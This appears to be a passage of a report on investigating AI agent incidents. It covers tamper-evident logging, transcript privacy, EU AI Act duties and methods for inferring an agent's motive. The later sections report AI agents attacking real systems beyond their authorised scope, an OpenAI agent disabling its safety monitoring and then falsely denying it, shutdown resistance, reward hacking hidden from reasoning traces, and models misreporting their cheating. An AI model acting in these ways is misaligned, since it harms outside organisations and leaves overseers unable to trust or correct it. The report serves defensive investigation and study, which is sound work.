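The settings backups help show what the agent was allowed to do. An investigator can use the latest backup from before the incident to approximate the settings in force at the time, and compare it with the next backup to see what changed.

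When an operator discards a container after a task, everything the agent wrote inside it is lost unless the operator stored a copy elsewhere. Restarting a container can also cause losses, as it did in some of OpenAI's transcripts.

A vendor may still have a copy of records that the computer has lost. The documentation for Warp, a development environment with a terminal, a code editor and agents, distinguishes between what the model provider retains, what Warp collects for analytics, and what the product stores, such as conversations and shared sessions. An investigator has to ask about each one, because the product may still store a conversation when a company has a zero data retention agreement, under which the model provider keeps no prompts or responses. Warp's zero data retention policy has exceptions for certain models and limits for customers who use their own account with a provider,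 so the investigator also needs to know which model and account the agent was using and what terms applied at the time.

### Comparing logs to find a gap

The agent's shell commands normally run under the account that owns the transcripts, so they can change or delete those files. An agent could do this without trying to hide anything, for example by deleting its own history along with other old files to free disk space. The user can also edit the transcript, for instance to shift blame onto the agent. A transcript from that account is therefore weak evidence by itself if anyone disputes what happened.

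A log copied to a central server as events happen, like Elastic's log of Cursor activity, is stronger evidence than one kept only on the laptop, because later changes on the laptop don't affect it. It can still be incomplete or wrong from the start, because software on the laptop produced it.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing OpenClaw's runtime log with its transcript. A tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering. The investigator has to compare the two before OpenClaw deletes the log. An account that can change one file can usually change the other, so a mismatch is more informative than a match.

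Identifiers link a transcript's entries, so if an entry's parent doesn't exist or a result has no matching call, part of the record is probably missing.

Comparing the transcript with an endpoint sensor's data is better still when the agent can't change that data. In the invented session, the sensor recorded the harness starting `./run_tests.sh` at 14:02:52. If the transcript went straight from the edit to the agent's final reply, the investigator would know to look for a missing call. The comparison could also expose falsified tool calls, like those in some of OpenAI's transcripts, if the transcript showed a command but the sensor recorded no matching process. It wouldn't work for tools that start no process, such as a harness's built-in editor.

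A gap shows that at least one record is incomplete, but not who caused it or why. A crashed hook script, a full disk or a sensor that misses short-lived processes could produce the same gap as a deliberate deletion.

### What a hash chain detects

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. With a good hash function, any change to the data will in practice change the hash. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that uses hashes to protect an agent's log. The package runs inside the agent and writes one line for each tool call, model call, approval or data access. Each line contains the hash of the previous line.

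For the three tool calls in the invented session, the chain might look like this, with made-up hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Line | Content | Hash of the previous line | This line's own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1: `cat README.md` | None | 5e1 |
| 2 | c2: edit `download.py` | 5e1 | a07 |
| 3 | c3: `./run_tests.sh` | a07 | 3bc |

Suppose someone changes line 2 to name a different file. The hash of line 2 is now d94, but line 3 still contains a07, so the check fails. Swapping two lines or removing line 2 would also make it fail.

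Anyone can run this check without a key or the vendor's permission, so customers can test a vendor's log themselves. But anyone who controls the whole file can change a record and recompute the later hashes. Zorz points out that an operator could delete a day's records this way and leave a consistent file. He still says a chain held by the operator proves that nobody altered or reordered a record. That seems too strong, because recomputing the hashes would hide those changes too. Such a chain is useful against accidents and careless edits but offers little protection against a dishonest operator.

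An outside witness, meaning a party the operator doesn't control, fixes much of this by periodically storing the number of records and the latest hash, in this case 3 and 3bc. If the operator later presents a file with two records, or one whose third hash isn't 3bc, the customer can detect the change. The operator could still alter anything recorded since the witness last stored these values, so the interval between updates matters. The witness also can't detect a tool call that never entered the log.

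Halo-record stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the original arguments. An investigator who finds `./run_tests.sh` in the sensor's data may be able to hash it and check whether it matches the log, but couldn't recover an unknown command from its hash. The package can also take in records from OpenTelemetry and MCP servers, so a company can use logs it already has, but the chain protects those records only from the moment they arrive.

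Kuan intends to fund the project by running a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in arguing for one. He says the project's users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

### Signing a session log and linking it to a commit

A company can also sign its logs. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed statement that links a piece of finished work to the agent sessions that contributed to it. Both work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and checking code packages, and their examples keep the session logs in Artifactory, a JFrog product.

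Their main use case is a commit, which is a saved version of a project's code. If the developer in the invented session committed the new `download.py`, the process would work as follows:

1. While the agent works, a collector attached to the harness writes a session log containing the prompts, tool calls, results and any reasoning trace it receives. The edit c2 appears as two events with the same identifier, one before the edit and one after. The second can include a hash of the edited file.
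2. The collector computes a digest of the log, which is a SHA-256 hash of the file's exact bytes, and uploads the log to a registry.
3. After the commit, the collector writes a statement that identifies the commit and cites the log by its location and digest. The statement also names the harness, the person accountable for the work and, where known, the model and any reviewer.
4. The collector signs the statement, so that any later change to it makes the signature invalid.
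5. Before the code goes into use, a separate program finds the statement for that commit, checks the signature and computes the log's digest again. If the statement is missing or a digest doesn't match, the program blocks the code.

The central part of the statement, with shortened and invented values, would look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    { "digest": { "gitCommit": "4be91c..." } }
  ],
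  "predicate": {
    "sessionsLogs": [
      {
        "uri": "https://logs.example.com/session-27.json",
        "digest": { "sha256": "90d2f7..." }
      }
    ],
    "owner": "developer@example.com"
  }
}
```

An investigator could trace a suspicious change from its commit to the statement and then to the session log. The reverse search is useful if a company learns that an MCP server was malicious, because it could list every session that used the server and then the commits those sessions affected. The statement can also contain digests of the instruction files the agent received, which would help show whether a file has changed since the agent read it.

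The link goes only as far as the session. If three sessions with 40 prompts between them produced a commit, the investigator still has to work out which prompt led to which edit. The connection to 203.0.113.77 would be missing, because it appears in neither the commit nor the session log. Kainan and Hershman also describe statements for code reviews and support cases, but these too begin with work that somebody wants to check, so an unexpected deletion in the user's photo folder wouldn't have a statement.

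Developers often rewrite commits before sharing their work, so Kainan and Hershman recommend producing the signed statement once the commit has reached the company's main branch. Until then, no signed statement protects the session logs.

### What a signature leaves open

Kainan and Hershman write that a valid signature on a statement shows that an approved signer produced that exact statement. The statement may still contain false claims or omit relevant facts.

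Their sample log illustrates the second point. An agent writes a file called `rate_limit.py` and reports that it has added a rate limiter, but the hash logged for the finished file, which begins `e3b0c442`, is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. This is probably a placeholder, since the sample only demonstrates the format. But a signature on that log would still be valid, and an investigator would notice the contradiction only by checking the hash against the file.

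Completeness is harder to check. If the collector misses a session, there will be no log of it, and nothing in the signed statement will reveal the omission. Kainan and Hershman want the checking program to treat missing evidence as a failure. This works if every commit must have a statement. In a company where people also write code by hand, a commit without a statement could come from a person or an unrecorded agent.

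GitHub lets a change through if a required check reports "skipped" or "neutral", so to block a change when evidence is missing, the program has to report a failure.

A signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting the log. But if the statement survives, its digest shows that the log existed, and an investigator can use the digest to check any copy that turns up later. Kainan and Hershman consider this useful when a company has to delete a log for privacy reasons, because the signed summary remains.

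The proposal works only if the agent cannot access the stored logs or the signing key. In the OpenAI incident, the agents took control of the package server they used as a message board. Kainan and Hershman identify that server as an installation of Artifactory. If OpenAI had kept its only copy of the session logs there, the agents might have been able to alter them. A company that adopts the proposal should therefore store its logs in a different registry from the one its agents download packages from.

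The following table compares the protection that hash chains and signed statements provide.

| Problem | Chain held by the operator | Chain with an outside witness | Signed statement that cites the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a record | Detectable only if a later record still contains the old hash | Detectable once the witness has stored a hash that covers the record | Detectable if the edit came after signing |
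| Someone deletes a record | Detectable only if a later record still contains its hash | Detectable once the witness has stored a hash that covers the record | Detectable if the deletion came after signing and the statement survives |
| The collector never received an event | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| A record was false when the collector wrote it | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable |

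Kainan and Hershman build on existing tools for software packages. In-toto provides the statement format, which SLSA also uses to record how a program was built. Sigstore, a signing service, enters signatures in a separate log, which could partly replace halo-record's witness. None of these links a commit to agent sessions. TRACE v0.2, a draft specification, comes closer because it covers the model's identity, the policy in force and a hash of the tool transcript. But its record describes an agent run and contains no link to the resulting commit.

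Kainan and Hershman describe the components of their system but report no results from using them, so there are no figures for how many sessions a collector would miss or how often the checks would block legitimate work. Those figures would matter more to an investigator than the strength of the signature.

### The case against recording everything

Investigators want every prompt, response and tool result, but a complete transcript also includes any password, customer record or internal plan the agent read.

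In *Blacklight*, Kramer (2026) surveyed the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI leave on a computer. He found that session files can contain internal addresses, deployment procedures, code, and commands that include credentials. Much of this information would otherwise be spread across several applications, so a transcript can save an intruder a lot of searching even if it contains no passwords. Other programs running under the user's account can often read these files. Kramer built his toolkit for authorised security teams. He recommends that companies locate agent files, monitor access to them and decide how long to keep them.

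Central storage removes some of these risks and adds others. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* (13 November 2026) reports that an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others. The key opened a storage area shared by the two companies, which held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had permission to use for training models. None of the records came from users who had turned on Privacy Mode.

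The theft exposed the records of fewer than 0.05% of users and the API credentials of fewer than 0.01% of customers. The attacker used credentials from the records to enter some of Cursor's business tools, and found archived source code, customer support data, summaries of other agent conversations and more credentials. On 29 October, the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store where Cursor users get add-ons. The copy was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received it.

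David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Fireworks discovered the unauthorised use of its credentials on 6 October 2026. Most of the stolen session records were therefore probably at least nine months old, and a six-month retention limit would have removed them. The attacker could still have used any newer records, and the case also shows the value of replacing credentials regularly. David reports that the breach also exposed transcripts from Notion AI, so one supplier's failure affected stored conversations from more than one company.

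Warp had a similar breach in October. An attack on one of its suppliers exposed agent logs and usage data, according to a report by the news site BleepingComputer cited in Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026). Zach Lloyd, who runs Warp, thought the breach might have affected about 1% of its users, which could mean about 8,000 people, since Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users. The company didn't say whether the logs contained prompts, source code or credentials. Warp had called in the security company CrowdStrike and law enforcement but hadn't released technical details, according to Antipov's Russian news report, *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* (2026).

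People also publish agent transcripts deliberately, for research or as examples. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* mentions an analysis that found real credentials in public transcripts.

Removing secrets before storage is better than searching for them afterwards, because by then someone may already have copied the file. Cursor responded to its breach by extending its automatic searches for secrets to more of its stored data. Halo-record redacts text in its summaries that matches common patterns, so it would miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

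Redaction can also destroy evidence. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had each replaced the stolen credentials in their records with "[REDACTED]", they would have lost one of the clues that connected their investigations. A hash of each credential would have preserved the match without revealing the credential, provided both companies computed it the same way. Hashing is reasonable for a long random token, but not for a phone number or a short password, because someone could hash every possible value until one matched.

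For most companies, it makes sense to keep different parts of the record for different periods. Identifiers, times, process numbers and digests take up little space and reveal relatively little, so a company could keep them for a year or more. It could delete full transcripts after a few weeks unless an alert or complaint gave it a reason to save them. Once the transcripts are gone, though, an investigator can't repeat a run with a passage removed, so a problem that nobody notices for months would be much harder to explain.

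### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

For some AI systems, the law will limit how soon a company can delete its logs. Three articles of the EU AI Act are the most relevant:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, roughly the company that develops the system, to keep those logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
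- Article 26 places the same retention duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the retention period.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that sorts job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a product subject to EU safety rules, such as a lift.

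As Kainan and Hershman explain, the duties concern a high-risk system while it is in operation, so they don't automatically cover an ordinary coding agent that a company uses to write software for that system. An agent that itself sorted job applications would be much more clearly covered. If its operator used OpenClaw and relied on the runtime log to meet the duty, a log deleted after 24 hours would fall far short of the required six months.

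None of the three articles requires a link from an action to the prompt that caused it, and the Act doesn't define a format for an agent's session record. A company might therefore meet the retention duty with a list of events that an investigator couldn't connect to any instruction. The provider and the deployer might also each keep logs for six months with no shared identifier to join them.

Some voluntary standards are more specific. The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, calls for logs of certain security-critical actions to include who approved each action and when, along with the parameters and result. Kuan told Zorz that another standard, AIUC-1, now requires runtime logs in which changes can be detected. A company that followed both would have better evidence of approvals and of later edits to the logs, but it would still have to decide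 whether to record which prompt led to each action.

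## What actions and written reasoning reveal about why an agent acted

Even a complete and genuine record of an agent's commands may not show why the agent ran them. Investigators want to know the reason because it affects what they should fix. If an agent deleted a folder because it misread an instruction, clearer instructions may solve the problem, but an agent that deleted the folder to get a passing score may look for another way to get one.

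An investigator can use the word "motive" in a limited sense, to mean a goal or belief that explains how the agent's behaviour would change if its circumstances did. For example, an agent that deletes files to free disk space should stop once there is plenty of space. The investigator can test this without deciding whether a language model has intentions as a person does.

### Actions that fit more than one motive

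Suppose an agent has deleted its own transcripts. It might have been clearing disk space, or it might have been hiding something. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it was hiding something, as against clearing space, after a piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the agent was hiding something ÷ probability of the evidence if it was clearing space)

Suppose the probability that the agent would delete the transcripts is 0.9 if it was hiding something and 0.8 if it was clearing space. An investigator who starts with even odds ends up with odds of 0.9 to 0.8, or a 53% probability that the agent was hiding something. The deletion raises the probability by only three percentage points because an ordinary clean-up would probably have removed the transcripts too.

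More actions of the same kind may add little evidence about why an agent acted. Ten deletions would raise the probability to 76% if each were independent evidence, but all ten could be part of a single clean-up. Even with Hugging Face's long log, it wasn't possible to establish whether the agents were looking for test solutions or information about the scorer.

A detail is much more informative if one of the motives makes it unlikely. Suppose the agent deleted its transcripts but left 40 gigabytes of old downloads on a nearly full disk. Leaving the downloads might have a probability of 0.6 if the agent was hiding something and 0.05 if it was clearing space. Together with the deletion, this raises the probability that the agent was hiding something to 93%.

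The result also depends on the starting probability. If the investigator had begun at one in 1,000, the same evidence would have raised it to only 1.3%. Nobody has reliable figures for how common each motive is among agents, so a precise percentage in an incident report would be misleading. The calculation is more useful for deciding which evidence to look for.

### An experiment on shutdown resistance

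Sometimes the best evidence comes from a new experiment. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model received a simple task, and several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the mechanism to finish it.

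Preventing the shutdown would help a model finish its task as well as preserve itself, so the action alone doesn't show which of the two these models were trying to do.

In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda re-examined the behaviour in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. They then changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the model stopped resisting.

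This result is fairly strong evidence against one version of the self-preservation theory, in which the model valued its survival enough to disobey clear orders. Suppose the result had a probability of 0.2 under that theory and 0.9 if the model was only trying to complete its task. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the result would raise the probability of the second to about 82%.

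A weaker preference for survival is harder to rule out, because an explicit prompt might be enough to override it. If an agent with that preference had a 0.7 probability of producing the result, the result would move even odds only to 56%. People who disagree about the experiment may therefore agree on what happened but be thinking of different kinds of self-preservation.

Unclear wording also doesn't fully explain the results of the larger set of trials. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The paper calls this surprising, since developers generally expect a system prompt to carry more weight. An investigator who repeats such an experiment should therefore vary an instruction's position as well as its wording.

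The same approach can work for an ordinary incident. If an agent might have deleted its transcripts to save space, an investigator could rerun the task on a machine with an almost empty disk. This resembles a removal test, except that the investigator chooses a change that the agent should react to differently depending on its motive.

### Why the same request can leave different traces

An agent may not repeat its actions when an investigator repeats a request. OpenClaw handled the same reminder request sometimes by scheduling a job and sometimes by editing `HEARTBEAT.md`. Someone who saw only the resulting files might think the user had made two different requests.

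Gruber and Hilgert identify three sources of variation:

- **Sampling:** The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of its text, and the software picks among them partly at random. One prompt can therefore lead to different reasoning and a different choice of tool.
- **Context:** Memory notes and workspace files change over time. A new note about the user's calendar, for instance, might affect how the agent sets the next reminder.
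- **Outside services:** A website or another service may return something different the next time, or take longer to reply.

OpenClaw didn't behave identically in every run, even though the researchers fixed every variable they could control. Its reasoning, sequence of tools and memory notes varied, while the configuration files, credential stores, folder layouts and patterns of file creation stayed the same. An investigator can therefore rely on a list of file locations from another study, but shouldn't assume that a particular choice of tool indicates a particular motive.

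Small differences also build up over a long run. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of matching the original, all 20 will match only 36% of the time. An early difference, such as reading a different file first, can make later differences more likely.

In a more serious example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If each run had a 9 in 43 chance of this, ten further runs would all stay within scope about 10% of the time, so that result would not be a good reason to doubt the original record.

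### What a replay can establish

Repeated replays, like removal tests, can show what makes an action more or less likely. But if the model sometimes takes the same action for different reasons, replays can't show which reason led to the original action, however many are run.

Suppose an agent runs a project's tests in eight out of ten replays. In its reasoning, it mentions the user's request in five of those eight and the README in the other three. The original run could belong to either group. The investigator could reasonably report that either text can lead the agent to run the tests, and that the user's request seems to be the more common reason.

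The point where a replay starts also limits what an investigator can conclude from it. In one of its evaluations, UK AISI gives a model a history of reasoning and actions in which an attempt to sabotage safety research has already begun. This tests whether the model continues the sabotage, but not how often it would start it. A replay that starts halfway through an incident has the same limit, because the most important choice may have come earlier.

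A replay also needs the same model version, and vendors withdraw old versions. Testing a newer version can give a very different result. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Anthropic's simulation of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An investigator who could test only Mythos 5.1 might conclude that the original behaviour was unusual, when it was normal for Mythos 5.

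The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The test doesn't show what they would do on a real network, or whether they would recognise one, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

If a vendor has withdrawn the model and kept no copy, the investigator has to rely on the original records. Tests of related models can still suggest explanations, but the investigator should name the version tested and not present its rate of the behavior as the original model's.

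### How much of the reasoning an investigator can read

A reasoning trace may contain the agent's reason in plain language, but many providers return only a summary and encrypted data. How much reasoning they return depends on the model, so two OpenClaw installations can hold very different amounts of it.

A summary of a model's reasoning may leave out the sentence that matters most. If the model briefly considered that a server might belong to someone else and then carried on, the summary might include only its plan to test the server. Gruber and Hilgert found Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries insightful and comprehensive, but without the full reasoning, an outsider can't easily check what such summaries omit.

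Gruber and Hilgert list recovering reasoning from encrypted data as an unsolved problem. An investigator should still preserve this data with the rest of the transcript, because the provider may be able to decrypt it and might agree, or be legally required, to do so.

### When the reasoning leaves out the cause

Even a full trace may omit what led to the action. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting hints in questions. If a model answers A to a multiple-choice question but answers C when a hint pointing to C is added, the hint probably changed the answer. Researchers can then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. If the reasoning instead presents C as the result of an ordinary calculation, it has left out an important cause.

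Gruber and Hilgert cite this study and another from 2025 as evidence that reasoning models often fail to mention the cues that shaped their answers. The tests showed that omissions happen, but they used models that are now old, so an investigator would need newer evidence to judge how common omissions are today.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (October 2026) use a training run that went wrong to explain why Google does not penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning. In that run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

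*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's full safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. Someone who searched only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was becoming less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

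In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, so the penalty likely caused the change. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model, so 36.4% is not an estimate for Gemini 4 Argon.

The figures also show that when a model omits its shortcuts more often, finding no mention of one is weaker evidence that it didn't take one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model took a shortcut, then finds no mention of one in its reasoning. If the model fails to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it takes, and never mentions one it didn't take, the probability of a shortcut falls to 10%. If it fails to mention 36.4%, the probability falls only to 27%.

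Models may also have less need to write down their reasoning because they can do more without writing it out. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its tests. In the paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

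One of the tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out their working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

Both times are estimates of difficulty, and a model's ability to solve mathematics problems without writing out the steps doesn't show how often it acts on unwritten reasons. But many choices that matter to an investigator, such as whether to delete a file or trust a web page, require far less calculation than a 40-minute competition problem, so a model with this ability could make them without writing anything about them.

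Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

The trace is still useful. Even at the end of Google's training run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks in its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, though AISI saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning, using the three main incidents in its assessment. The software would have caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

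How much weight a passage of reasoning deserves depends on its content. If a model mentions a fact in its reasoning, it probably had access to that fact at the time. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, so it would be hard to argue that this agent had no information about the limit. This doesn't establish why the agent exceeded the limit, but it rules out some innocent explanations.

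Reasoning that counts against an action, such as "this is a real company", is usually better evidence of why the agent acted than reasoning that justifies the action. An agent might write "this is only a simulation" because that belief led it to act, or because it was going to act anyway and was making an excuse. The sentence is likely in both cases, so it does little to show which one happened.

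The reasoning can also suggest what to test. If it mentions a line in a README, the investigator can rerun the model without that line, which is quicker than testing every passage in a long context. The investigator can then rely on the test result instead of the model's description of its own reasons.

### Asking the agent afterwards

When an investigator asks an agent why it did something, the model generates a new answer from the question and whatever remains in its context. If the investigator pastes an old transcript into a new session, the model has much the same evidence as the investigator. It may give a plausible interpretation, but it isn't recalling the original computation.

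It therefore makes sense to treat an agent's answer as a claim to check against the records. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that an OpenAI agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. An investigator who had only the agent's answer would have been wrong about what it did. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

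An agent may falsely deny running a command without intending to deceive. For instance, the harness may have replaced part of the conversation with a summary that omits the command. An investigator should check what was in the agent's context when it answered before drawing conclusions about its honesty.

UK AISI asked models about their conduct after they had attempted to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. The models did not consistently admit the attempts, and they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. AISI found that even when models acknowledged an action that met its definition of cheating, they often described it as allowed. It suggests that some models may have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

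An investigator should ask an agent what it did and whether it broke any rules as separate questions. The system record may confirm the agent's answer to "Did you open this file?" But the answer to "Did you do anything wrong?" also depends on what the model counts as wrong, so an agent could report its actions truthfully and still answer no.

How an investigator asks a question can also change the answer. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic questioned it about its attack, sometimes acknowledging that its actions might have had real consequences. It was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The published account doesn't establish whether the model was more candid in private or was responding to a hint about what the questioner wanted.

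An investigator can reduce this problem by wording each question in several neutral ways, repeating it in fresh sessions and saving every exchange. The most useful answers contain something new that the investigator can check, such as the name of a file nobody had examined.

### How Anthropic changed its account of the incidents

Anthropic's investigation shows how much a conclusion about motive can change once researchers test it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity.

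All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside supplier. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the simulation, as Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning.

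In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". For the new assessment, researchers read the reasoning more thoroughly, asked follow-up questions and examined the models' internal activity. They also reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence in the context.

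The detailed analysis covers three of the incidents, each with a different model:

| Model | What its reasoning stated | What the reruns found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The environment was a simulation | Clearer signs of a real environment made little difference; unambiguous evidence made it stop |
| Internal research model | The environment was a replica of the whole internet, until the model realised it was real and stopped | In most reruns, the model continued the attack |
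| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company but part of the exercise | With clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model proceeded much less often |

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most serious. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

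If the model had attacked only because it believed the environment was simulated, evidence against that belief should have changed its behaviour. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly continued. In several places in the original transcript, it had responded to signs that it was on the real internet by writing that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

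Still, the belief seems to have made some difference, because the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. The results fit a model that would set aside considerable doubt to finish its task but would not attack a system it was certain was real. Anthropic describes two faults, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify the model's actions) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

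Another test gave each tool call's output to a separate copy of Mythos 5 without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may appear, because even an unbiased reader might have given some weight to the history the model had in the incident. That history included a prompt that ruled out internet access and hours of earlier work in which the model treated the environment as a simulation. The edited reruns are more persuasive because they kept the history and changed the evidence.

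The internal research model appeared to behave more responsibly in its original run. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong answer, and stopped as soon as it discovered its mistake. But in most of the reruns it kept attacking the target, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck. A single good action can be as poor a guide to a model's motives as an incriminating one. Someone with only the original transcript might have concluded that the model could be relied on to stop when it recognised real harm.

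Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. In reruns, the model proceeded much less often when there were clues that the attack was unauthorised, which suggests that permission affected its decision. Anthropic still considers the model's behaviour reckless because it almost never questioned or checked its assumption.

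These differences affect what would prevent another incident. Stating clearly which systems were in scope might have stopped Opus 4.7. It would be less reliable for Mythos 5, which kept going despite considerable evidence about where it was. All three would have been harmless to outsiders if the exercise had been properly disconnected from the internet.

Anthropic was investigating its own products, so it had an interest in the conclusions. Its second account is harsher than its first, which is somewhat reassuring. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to other transcripts and to employees. METR could test whether Anthropic's choice of edits or starting points influenced the findings.

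### Reading a model's internal activity

Besides its written reasoning, a model calculates large sets of numbers called activations as it processes text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. This work could give an investigator evidence that doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately.

One simple technique is to train a probe, a small program that distinguishes between a model's activations on two kinds of examples, such as descriptions of real and simulated systems. Researchers then run the probe on the activations from an incident. If it classifies them as "real" but the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was simulated, the investigator has a discrepancy to explain.

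Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decisions. The team used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now gives priority to research that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because companies need to investigate such incidents. Some of its tools translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

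The results from the incidents are also tentative. Anthropic reports that its analysis of Mythos 5 "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements contradicted its internal state or were more confident than that state justified. It also reports weak evidence that the internal research model had rationalised what it found so that it could continue the task. The edited reruns support Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5 more strongly, because they show what the model did when its evidence changed.

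A probe can also detect information that had no effect on the action. A model might represent the possibility that a system is real and then choose its next command for other reasons. To find out whether the information mattered, researchers can alter the relevant activations during a rerun and see whether the model acts differently. Altering them could have side effects, since the same activations may help represent several things at once.

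Most investigators couldn't use these methods themselves, because the methods require access to the model's weights, which vendors of commercial models rarely release. They also require the context from the time of the incident, since different text produces different activations. A company investigating a deletion by a commercial agent would have to preserve that context and ask the vendor to run the analysis while the vendor still had the version of the model that the agent used.
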